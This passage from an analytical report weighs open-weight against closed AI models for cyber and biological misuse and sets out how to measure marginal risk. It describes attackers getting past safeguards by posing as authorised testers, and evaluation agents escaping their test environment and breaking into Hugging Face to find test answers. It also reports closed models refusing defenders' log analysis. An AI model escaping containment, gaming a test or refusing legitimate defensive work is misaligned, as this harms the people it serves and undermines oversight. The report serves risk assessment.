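| Acronis, November 2026 | Commercial models, for building the system | Abliterated models on the operator's own or rented computers, for attacks | Yes |

The attack on Taiwan's government lasted four days in July 2026 and used up to eight agents at once. The Israeli security company Dream found that the attackers had built their system from two open-source agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*. When one approach failed, the system had another agent search the internet for an alternative. The attackers got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

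Dream couldn't determine which model the agents used. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised test, which they would hardly have needed to do with an abliterated model. Dream thinks the operator very likely has links to China because the internal messages were in simplified Chinese, but the language is weak evidence of who ordered the attack.

According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers called this the first observed end-to-end autonomous attack on a government. Anthropic had already claimed a first for GTG-1002, whose victims also included government agencies. In July, a third company, Sysdig, announced what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Each claim depends on how the company defines autonomy. In the Anthropic case, for example, people chose the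 targets.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse contains two more cases in which attackers had several models available. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political organisations had agents check findings from different AI models. A Russian-speaking criminal ran an open-source penetration-testing platform through a local gateway to AI models and stole access keys for several AI companies' services. Anthropic doesn't report that either attacker used an uncensored model.

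The activist used only stolen access keys for a month, so the requests appeared to come from paying customers. Account-level monitoring would mix the attacker's requests with a real customer's, and banning the account would also cut off the customer. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

These few cases can't show how common such combinations are, because a closed provider sees only the part of an attack that uses its own model. Acronis could see both the open and closed parts only because the operator left the whole system exposed.

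### When closed models refused the defenders

Refusals made the Taiwanese operator's work harder. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, refusals also hindered the company's security team.

The attack on Hugging Face was an accident rather than misuse, and no open-weight model took part in it. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* explains that OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model with their safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face didn't know this when it first published its account of the attack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the link five days later.

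Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, had detected the intrusion. The security team then wanted agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the log to closed models through their commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

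The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that it says would usually have taken days. The model was useful here because of the lack of refusals that SaferAI had seen in it. Running it privately also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords mentioned in it, inside the company.

The incident shows that refusals can delay defenders when they need to act quickly, though Hugging Face doesn't say how long it spent on the closed models. Help Net Security writes that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch to GLM-5.2, but Hugging Face's own account doesn't go that far. The company had already detected the attack, and people could have read the logs more slowly. Few victims could do the same as Hugging Face, because GLM-5.2 needs powerful hardware. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model ready before an attack.

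Several people with an interest in the outcome have used the case to argue about policy. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. He told Forlini that defenders need the same abilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, writing that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

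Nvidia, which sells chips used to run open models, cited the incident when it launched an alliance to promote open models for defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. Help Net Security reports that he rejected the claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted rigorous tests before release to determine whether a model raises risk. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, so he isn't neutral either.

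The incident alone can't settle that argument, because the same model can help attackers and defenders. But it exposes a weakness in safeguards that rely on what a user sends. GTG-1002 got Claude's help by pretending to be defenders, while Hugging Face's real defenders couldn't get help. Acronis likewise doesn't know whether the Taiwanese operator could have met the models' requests for proof with a forged document. A provider that relaxed its filters for anyone claiming to investigate an attack would also relax them for attackers who made that claim.

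Verifying a user's identity outside the conversation avoids part of this problem. Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions. Such a programme helps only organisations that join before they need it. Using it would also have required Hugging Face to send the attacker's data and its own stolen passwords to another company. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself.

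## What a new open model should be compared with

Amodei wanted tests before release to determine whether an open-weight model raises risk. The result of such a test depends on what attackers already have. The added risk, or marginal risk, of a new model *m* is

marginal risk = *U*(*S* with *m*) − *U*(*S*)

Here *S* is the set of models and tools that attackers already have, and *U* measures how much attackers can achieve with a given set, such as the share of harmful tasks they complete. The uplift formula of Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues is a special case in which *S* is one weak open-weight model and *m* is a closed one. Two people can agree on every test score for a new model and still disagree about its marginal risk if they include different models and tools in *S*.

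### OpenAI's comparisons for gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues explain that when OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because the company could do little about misuse once the weights were public.

Wallace and colleagues tested three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without any malicious fine-tuning. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had also learned to use a browser, while the rivals had no browser. An attacker could have improved the rivals in the same ways, so this comparison underestimates *S* and exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. They acknowledge this and say that they couldn't fine-tune every rival. For a release decision, exaggerating what gpt-oss adds is safer than understating it. If gpt-oss barely beats unimproved rivals, its lead over improved ones would probably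 be even smaller.

The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss had little or no lead on three of the four main biology tests. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and with all three rival models on Gryphon Free Response, and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench it beat all three by a statistically significant margin. The version without malicious fine-tuning did too, so the lead isn't due entirely to the extra training.

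OpenAI also compared the released version of gpt-oss, without a browser, with the rival models. On most tests, another open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well. This comparison is fairer to the rivals, but attackers can alter all four models. OpenAI did not compare fine-tuned versions of all four, which would have been the most useful test.

More competing models also came out during testing. SecureBio, the outside tester, compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek's model because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after it had finished its analysis. It found the fine-tuned gpt-oss about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser.

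To estimate what an open-weight model could do with search, OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI inferred from public statements that the product ran on a version of DeepSeek R1 adapted for browsing. Including it is reasonable, since anyone can connect an open-weight model to a browser. Doing so raises *U*(*S*) and lowers the estimate of what gpt-oss adds.

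Perplexity Deep Research is a rough substitute for what an attacker could build. Perplexity designed it for general research, so someone who trained R1 to search for biology information might do better. It also came out in February 2025, before the newer R1-0528. But Perplexity's search system may be better than anything an attacker could put together. OpenAI had no way to measure the error in either direction.

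OpenAI used the helpful-only o3 as an upper limit on the help an attacker could get from closed models. Real attackers get less, because jailbreaks often fail and pieces of an answer are less useful than the whole. This choice makes *S* look stronger than it was and gpt-oss look less dangerous. Leaving out ChatGPT Agent, a more capable closed model that OpenAI already sold, has the opposite effect.

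OpenAI also uses o3 as a marker for the High level, and the helpful-only version is better suited to that use because the marker doesn't depend on what attackers can get from o3. Scoring below o3 is good evidence that gpt-oss is below High, but weaker evidence that it adds nothing to what attackers already have.

In the cyber tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the ordinary commercial version of o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. This baseline is more realistic because a paying attacker could get nearly all of o3's help on such exercises.

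OpenAI compared gpt-oss with each alternative separately, so it measured roughly *U*(*m*) − *U*(the best alternative). In the formula for marginal risk, the attacker can instead use gpt-oss together with everything in *S*. The two calculations give the same answer only if gpt-oss doesn't work better in combination with something attackers already have.

### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

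Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed measuring how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Many arguments about open models at the time did not make this comparison. For example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was already on the internet. Some of the 25 co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

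Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who is behind it, the risk that exists without open models, the existing defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily defenders could adapt, and the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stress that this doesn't make the six studies wrong, but that the studies don't show an increase in risk on their own.

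They also judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used other automated tools for years and there was no evidence of anyone doing it successfully with open models. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable, because anyone can fine-tune an open image generator on pictures of a particular person. Since the judgement about software flaws was made in February 2024, the operator in Taiwan has used abliterated models to attack real websites, so the lack of evidence is now a much weaker reason to consider that risk low.

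The US government took up the idea the same year, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote a report on open weights in response to a presidential order. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them.

NTIA counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and from open models already released. The last comparison matters most for a release decision, because restricting a new model achieves little if attackers can download an equally dangerous one.

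The purpose was to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA added that releasing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. It also admitted that current evidence could hardly show whether a future model would meet the conditions, since most research examines models already released.

These conditions work poorly for combinations because they compare open models separately with closed models, search engines and older open models. If an attack needs both an open-weight model and a closed one, neither poses the risk alone, so separate comparisons can miss it. The formula gives the right result if *S* includes everything the attacker could use together.

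Since OpenAI released gpt-oss, developers such as Thinking Machines and Meta have mostly used existing open-weight models as the baseline. OpenAI justified the release partly by comparing gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and others, and Meta then included gpt-oss in the baseline for its Code World Model.

Tse and colleagues are stricter, and want developers to set lower limits on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's safeguards can remove some of the risk after release. They note that nobody has yet set out specific limits for open-weight models.

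### One model with three different marginal risks

The vulnerable-code experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how much depends on *S*. If attackers have no other model, releasing Llama 2 70B raises their success rate from 0% to about 3%. If they already have Claude 3 Opus, which refuses every harmful request and so also scores 0% alone, the release raises it to about 43%.

But if attackers have Opus and Mistral 7B, they already succeed about 50% of the time. Llama does worse with Opus than Mistral does, so it may add nothing. But if the Llama pair succeeds on some tasks where the Mistral pair fails, an attacker who tried both pairs, and could tell when one had worked, would succeed more often. The combined rate would be about 71% if the two pairs' successes were independent, and could reach 92% if they never succeeded on the same task. So Llama's marginal risk in this case could be anywhere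 from 0 to 43 percentage points, and the published success rates aren't enough to determine the figure.

The amount a model adds also depends on the order of release. The table shows how many percentage points each release adds if attackers use whichever single model or pair does best.

| Order of release | First release adds | Second release adds | Third release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3 | 21.0 | 25.4 |
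| Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B | 0 | 42.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B | 0 | 49.7 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 49.7 points, but each model's share depends heavily on the release order. The first row shows the order in which the companies actually released the models. Llama 2 70B looked almost harmless when it came out. Its weights didn't change afterwards, but the release of Opus made them far more useful to an attacker.

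In the first row, the closed model has the largest marginal risk of the three. This is consistent with a warning by Jones and colleagues that even a well-behaved model could have a large marginal risk. A developer who compares open releases only with one another would attribute the whole rise to the open models.

Comparing models separately, as OpenAI did, would have given the wrong answer here about Mixtral 8x7B, which scored slightly higher than Mistral 7B when each was used alone but much lower when each was combined with Opus. Llama 2 70B alone scores 3% and Mistral alone scores 24%, so Llama would seem to add nothing for an attacker who has Mistral. That is true only if Mistral also works at least as well with Opus. It did in this experiment, but that couldn't be predicted from the separate scores.

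### Search alone

The choice of baseline is easiest to study in an experiment where researchers control what people can use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five laboratory tasks that model the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off.

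The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. On that measure, adding AI to search gave novices no benefit.

With so few successes, the AI group's true success rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The tasks turned out to be much harder, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

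Other measures favoured AI slightly. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that written advice didn't.

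The trial is good evidence that high scores on biology tests don't translate directly into laboratory success. Novices in the AI group didn't always know which questions to ask or when an answer was wrong. Those who used the models more did no better on the one task Hong and colleagues checked for this.

The trial is weaker evidence about open-weight models in 2026, because all the models it tested were closed and the newest came out in August 2025. Open-weight models of that time were generally weaker, so a novice would probably have gained no more from them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since agents or specialised biology tools could help more than a chat window. They also separated the tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers,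 helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

Search without AI is also becoming an unrealistic baseline. To create it, the researchers had to block AI summaries in search engines as well as chatbots, and four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. The comparison measures how much AI has added since people had only search. A developer deciding whether to release a model in 2026 needs to know how much one more model adds, which is probably less.

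### Existing open-weight models

Any sensible *S* includes existing open-weight models, because attackers can certainly get them and nobody can take them back. Which ones it includes depends on the attacker's hardware. Someone with a good home computer can run Meta's Muse Glimmer but not Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. Muse Glimmer scored higher than two models of similar size on a test of web research, so it may add something for that person and nothing for a team that can run Kimi K3.

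*S* should also include uncensored copies of older models. Otherwise, a new model would get credit for answering questions that older ones could answer but refuse to. On Gryphon Free Response, where the rival models also refused some questions, OpenAI partly allowed for this by using jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. This approximates the effect of fine-tuning with less effort.

### Closed models, with and without their safeguards

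AISI estimates that closed models are still four to seven months ahead of open ones, so hardly any open release would look risky if every closed model counted as fully available to attackers. Kapoor and colleagues recommend examining how well a closed service's safeguards work before assuming that the service is safer. This examination also helps avoid the assumption that the safeguards do nothing.

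A closed model that refuses harmful requests still belongs in *S*, because it answers harmless ones. Including it can make a new open-weight model look more dangerous, as Opus did with Llama, or less dangerous. In the benchmark by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, Kimi K2 answered 50% of the questions alone and Qwen3-235B answered 73%. An attacker with Kimi K2 and no closed model would therefore gain 23 points from Qwen3. With GPT-5's help, Kimi K2 reached 76% and Qwen3 stayed at 73%, so an attacker who already had GPT-5 and Kimi K2 would gain nothing measurable from Qwen3. Some of the 23 points come from Kimi K2's refusals, and each score has a margin of error of several points, but the difference between the two cases is large.

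A jailbroken closed model makes a stronger *S*, but how realistic it is varies greatly from model to model. In the same benchmark, the best jailbreak worked well on o3-mini and hardly at all on GPT-5. It would therefore be nearly right to treat o3-mini as if it had no safeguards, but doing the same for GPT-5 would assume attackers have abilities they couldn't get. An open-weight model that matched a non-refusing GPT-5 would then seem to add nothing, when it would actually add a great deal.

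The jailbreak must also be one that the attacker in question can carry out. A jailbreak that takes an expert weeks is a fair baseline for a professional team but not for an ordinary user, who would gain much more from a downloadable model that complies at once.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

A comparison on release day also leaves out what happens later. A developer can repair or withdraw a closed model but can't recall released weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even if download sites remove an open-weight model, people with copies can pass them on. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, one of the weak models in the 2024 experiments, through BitTorrent. NTIA describes this file-sharing system as designed to avoid control by any one party.

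Suppose attackers succeed at some task 10% of the time with the tools they have. A closed service with a weak filter raises their success rate to 30%, and then another developer releases an open-weight model that would also raise it to 30%. On release day the open model doesn't change the success rate. Six months later the closed service fixes its filter. Attackers would have fallen back to 10% without the open model, but they still have it and stay at 30%, so it now adds 20 percentage points. A developer who justifies a release by saying that an equally capable closed model is already available is therefore assuming that the closed model will stay available on the same terms.

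This difference is smaller in practice for the largest models because, as NTIA notes, they are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to stop have more effect. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies hosting specific open models know which ones their customers use, so developers could work with them on monitoring. Some hosts, such as Abliteration.ai and similar services, do not want this monitoring.

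### How small increases add up

Suppose developers agree not to release a new open-weight model if it raises attackers' success rate by more than 3 percentage points over the best open model available. In January the rate is 10%, and five developers then release models one after another.

| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Increase over existing models | Increase since January |
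|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 13% | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 13% | 16% | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 16% | 19% | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 19% | 22% | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 22% | 25% | 3 | 15 |

Every developer follows the rule, but by the end attackers succeed two and a half times as often. A second rule limiting the total increase since January to 8 points would have stopped the third release, as would a fixed ceiling of 18% on the success rate.

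Measurement error can also hide real increases. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several percentage points wide on some of their tests, so a real increase of 3 points could easily pass as no increase. They also warn that a series of open releases could push abilities up to the High level without any single release standing out, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns about successive releases that each seem acceptable.

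The usual defence of the marginal approach is that holding back a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equivalent. That is a good argument for releasing a model that is no better than existing ones, but it doesn't apply to the developers in the table, each of whom released a slightly better model.

The example also assumes that defences stay the same. They can improve, so Kapoor and colleagues include defenders' ability to adapt in their framework. In cybersecurity, the same new models can help find and repair flaws. Attackers' success might then rise more slowly than their abilities, or not at all. Whether defenders keep up depends on the kind of harm, and it became one of the main points of a public dispute in 2026.

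### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to alarm officials in Washington. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that a White House official accused Moonshot of copying American models to build Kimi K3. They also report that the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that did this. Technology companies began to fear a ban on open-weight models.

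Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that had declined to sign. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 signatories by early August.

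The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered copies are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition for three main reasons. Attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. Open models let many outside researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models aren't safe by default, since people can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. The signatories also want protections to respond to demonstrated harms.

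Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. He adds that the tests would work only if they also applied in China.

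He also rejected the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He doubts that wide access favours defenders mainly because of biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years. The signatories' best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where defenders can repair software quickly and Hugging Face used an open model after closed ones had refused. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that security researchers had complained that safeguards on Anthropic's own models blocked defensive work.

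Both can be right about their own examples. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the models of 2025 gave novices little practical help in a laboratory, which weakens Amodei's case as it applies to them. But he is warning about more capable models, and the trial can't show what those will do.

The stronger objection to the signatories is that protections that wait for demonstrated harm will often come after the weights are public, when no one can withdraw them. NTIA noted in 2024 that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after release. Testing before release avoids this problem, but Amodei doesn't specify how capable a model must be to need testing or what testers should compare it with. Testers who consider only absolute ability could block an open model that adds nothing to what attackers can already download, while those who consider only marginal risk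 could approve all five models in the invented series.

Each side also has money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, and that David Sacks and other critics see a risk of rules that protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei says that protecting Anthropic's business has never been his aim. Two days before the letter, Axios had placed OpenAI on Anthropic's side, and OpenAI then signed the letter. The two positions are compatible because the letter opposes a ban and premature restrictions but does not reject safety tests.

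Apart from their remarks on distillation, both sides treat open and closed models as alternatives. A tester who followed either argument could compare a new open model with a closed one and never ask what an attacker would gain by using both.

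## Testing a model together with the partners an attacker could give it

To measure a new model's marginal risk directly, a tester would test what attackers can do with everything they already have, then add the model and test again. Nobody can test every combination, because Hugging Face alone hosts thousands of uncensored models and an attacker can use any of them with any closed model, search engine or scaffold. Testers therefore have to find a shortcut that covers many combinations at once, or test only a few.

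### Using the strongest model as a ceiling

The shortcut is to test the strongest model available, in a helpful-only version and by itself, and treat its score as a ceiling. OpenAI did this when it used o3 as an upper limit on the help that closed models could give an attacker. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a task with *k* steps that must all succeed. If *p*ᵢ(*m*) is the chance that model *m* completes step *i*, an attacker who gives each step to the best model in a set *M* succeeds with probability

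*P*(*M*) = max *p*₁(*m*) × max *p*₂(*m*) × … × max *p*ₖ(*m*)

where each "max" picks the best model in *M* for that step. If one helpful-only model is best at every step, the attacker gains nothing from the others, and a single test covers every combination in the set. The ceiling will usually be somewhat too high, because attackers get less help from a model that has its safeguards on.

The argument also assumes that the strong model doesn't do better when the task is divided. Splitting lowered GPT-4.1's scores on questions it was willing to answer, which fits the assumption. But in the 2024 manipulation experiment, splitting raised Mistral 7B's success rate from 47% to 68% without any partner. A tester can allow for this by giving the strong model the task both whole and in pieces and using the higher score.

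If the strongest model scores below the level a developer considers dangerous, so does every combination under the ceiling, and the open release passes the test. A score above that level doesn't show that the release is dangerous, because it doesn't measure what the open model adds.

OpenAI had nearly reached this point when it released gpt-oss, because it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as a model from the same family as o3, with web research, a remote browser, a terminal and access to outside data. With ChatGPT Agent as the ceiling, OpenAI could not have used the shortcut to clear gpt-oss in biology.

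Most developers of open-weight models can't use the shortcut anyway, because they have no helpful-only version of a competitor's closed model.

### Where the ceiling fails

The ceiling fails if no single model is best at everything. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, tested how well 15 general models could operate specialised protein-design software. They divided a design task with possible harmful uses into a planning stage and eight steps, ran each model ten times on each, and supplied the correct results of earlier steps where needed. Seven closed models refused everything. The other eight were mostly good at finding information and choosing tools, and worse at combining biological theory with tool use, but which model performed best varied from step to step.

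Cai and colleagues suggest estimating a model's chance of completing the whole workflow by multiplying its success rates on the eight steps. This gives about 3% for the best single model. Using the highest rate any model achieved at each step gives about 7%, so by this estimate a mixture of models would be two and a half times as likely to complete the workflow as the best single model.

With only ten runs per step, some of the highest rates were probably due to luck, so the 7% is likely too high. The seven models that refused include some of the most capable, and a helpful-only version of one of them might have the highest rate at every step. The ceiling would then hold again.

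A partner can also supply something that the strongest model lacks. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) describes a language model connected, for ordinary scientific work, to Rosetta, established software that designs proteins from physical principles. The combination matched specialised models and human experts on standard designs, and did comparably well with unusual building blocks that machine-learning tools can't handle. Testing a stronger language model without Rosetta would not set an upper limit on what this combination can do. A tester could give the stronger model every tool an attacker might have, but would then already be testing a combination.

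Search may also make up for knowledge that a model lacks. Casper and colleagues describe a model trained without material on biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. They suspect that a model that knows a subject also searches it better, as human experts do, but to their knowledge nobody had tested this directly in large models. If they are right, a weak model with search will still do no better than a strong model with search. If search makes up for most of the difference in knowledge, the choice of model matters much less.

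Models can also catch one another's mistakes. Suppose a strong model gets each of eight steps right 80% of the time, so it completes the whole task 17% of the time. A weaker model then checks its work and flags half of the mistakes and none of the correct steps, and the strong model redoes the flagged steps once. Each step now succeeds 88% of the time and the whole task 36% of the time. Adding the weaker model more than doubles the success rate, even if it couldn't have done any of the steps itself.

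The gain would be smaller if the checker tended to miss the strong model's mistakes, and Jones and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that different models' failures are correlated. If a second copy of the strong model could catch the same mistakes as the checker, the tester could keep the ceiling by letting the strong model check itself.

### Designing a direct test

If there is no reliable ceiling, the tester has to run combinations, choosing partners that fit the attacker's hardware and access. For a new open-weight model, sensible partners are the best closed model the attacker could reach, with its safeguards on, a search engine, and any specialised software used in the field. For a new closed model, the main partner is the best uncensored model the attacker could run. Scores from separate tests don't reliably predict the best partner, as the results for Mixtral and Mistral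 7B showed, so a short trial of several candidates is safer.

The tester then needs to separate the effect of the combination from the effects of its parts. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) does this for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. The researchers ran 150 cases with neither of two skills, with each skill alone, and with both. Across nine models, no attacks succeeded without the skills, and at most 1.7% succeeded with one. With both skills and neutral instructions, the success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% on DeepSeek-V4. A test of two models needs the same four conditions, plus a control in which one model does every part of the task that was split between them.

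Every condition should use the same scaffold, unlike in the experiment that paired gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.2. The scaffold also has to be good enough for the model to use its partner. Teneggi found that instructions alone often failed to make the language model operate Rosetta, and that the design of the software environment was essential. A tester who tried only instructions might have concluded that the model couldn't operate Rosetta.

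The single model and the combination also have to get equal budgets. In the 2024 hacking-script experiment, Mixtral succeeded 10.8% of the time with one request, while Mixtral and Opus together succeeded 21.5% of the time with five. With five attempts at each task, Mixtral would have succeeded at least once on up to about 44% of the tasks if the attempts were independent, and on only 10.8% if it failed on the same tasks every time. The one-model control also used five requests, but they were for pieces of the split task. Jones and colleagues did not test five attempts at the whole task, although an attacker who can run a script to see whether it works could easily make them.

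The tester also has to decide in advance when to stop, because there is always another partner or scaffold to try. Stopping makes sense once a combination passes the level that would change the developer's decision about release. Otherwise, the tester could stop when the budget runs out, or when several new partners in a row have added less than the margin of error.

A longer run of failures is stronger evidence that a combination rarely succeeds. If a combination fails all of 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). If it fails all ten of ten attempts, the rate could be as high as 26%. Several models scored zero on steps of Cai and colleagues' workflow, based on ten runs or fewer.

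### What testing combinations costs

Jones and colleagues paired each of five weak models with each of three strong ones and tested the 15 pairs on vulnerable code. With 300 examples per pair, they had 4,500 programs to grade. Single-model controls and pairs of closed models brought the total to 12,000.

As an example of what experts cost, Jones and colleagues mention another team that spent $200,000 on about 3,500 technical multiple-choice questions, or $57 each. Grading a program is different work from writing a question, but at that price, grading the 12,000 programs for just one of the four tasks would cost nearly $700,000.

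The number of outputs grows quickly as the test becomes more realistic.

| Design | Outputs to grade |
|---|---|
| 15 pairs, 300 examples, one scaffold, one attempt | 4,500 |
| The same with three scaffolds | 13,500 |
| The same with three scaffolds and ten attempts | 135,000 |
| One new closed model paired with each of the 3,471 uncensored models that 10a Labs counted, 300 examples, one attempt | 1,041,300 |

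Testing models in pairs makes even a modest survey much larger. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, covers 23 open-weight and four closed models. Pairing each open-weight model with each closed one would mean testing 92 pairs instead of 27 single models. The study asked each question once, with no follow-up, and treats all its figures as lower bounds. Fine-tuning adds more versions to test. Casper and colleagues consider it too expensive to test every way of altering even one model, because the training data, the length of training and other settings all affect the result.

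Testing in two stages would require fewer outputs. The tester could first run all 15 pairs on 50 examples each (750 outputs), then run the best three on 300 new examples each (900 more). The total of 1,650 is a little over a third of 4,500. The second stage needs new examples because the pairs that did best in the first stage probably did so partly by luck. With only 50 examples, the first stage would usually find a pair far ahead of the rest, but it could miss one better by a few points.

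Automatic screening can cover far more pairs if the tester knows what to look for. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes a program that checked all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 agent skills. Each skill was safe by itself. The program looked for ten forbidden patterns, such as one skill that can read files paired with another that can send data over the internet.

The method flagged 22.25% of the skill pairs, but people who checked a sample of the flagged pairs judged only about 18% of them valid, which suggests a real problem in roughly 4% of all pairs. The method works because a program can detect which permissions a skill uses. There is no comparable list of a language model's abilities, so a tester can find out what two models do together only by running them.

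### What developers and institutes have tested

System cards and institutes' reports from 2025 and 2026 contain few tests of combinations. The closest tests give one language model a set of specialised tools, as Cai and colleagues did. Pairs of a closed model that refuses and an open-weight model that complies appear mainly in academic experiments.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested four closed and three open-weight models for the US research organisation RAND. The models had to choose suitable biological software for 61 problems and then operate two specialised programs in simple exercises. They chose software well when a question gave no context, but less well when it described a realistic project. They could often operate the programs, but not reliably. The open-weight models rarely refused, while the closed models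 often refused or were blocked by their providers' filters.

Lee and colleagues say in a footnote that they did not explore switching between more and less permissive models, although an attacker would have reason to switch because some models refuse more than others.

A ceiling test requires a model with fewer safeguards, and outside testers sometimes get access to one. In April 2026, SecureBio had access for a week to two versions of GPT-5.5 before its release, with OpenAI's biological content filters off. The model did very well on knowledge tests. But its refusal training was still in place, and it refused so often on the protein-design workflow that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

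SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a later test that also included a "railfree" variant of the model, which scored higher than any earlier model on one of the tests that required using tools. The report rates GPT-5.6 Sol as highly capable across all of SecureBio's biology tests, including the protein-design workflow.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* warned that general models and biological software may have abilities together that testers wouldn't see in either alone, and that these combinations could help non-experts use existing tools and help experts go beyond what is possible now. The paper lists testing the two together as future work and reports no tests of its own. The Forum's members include the largest closed-model developers, so its call for future work suggests that such tests are not yet routine.

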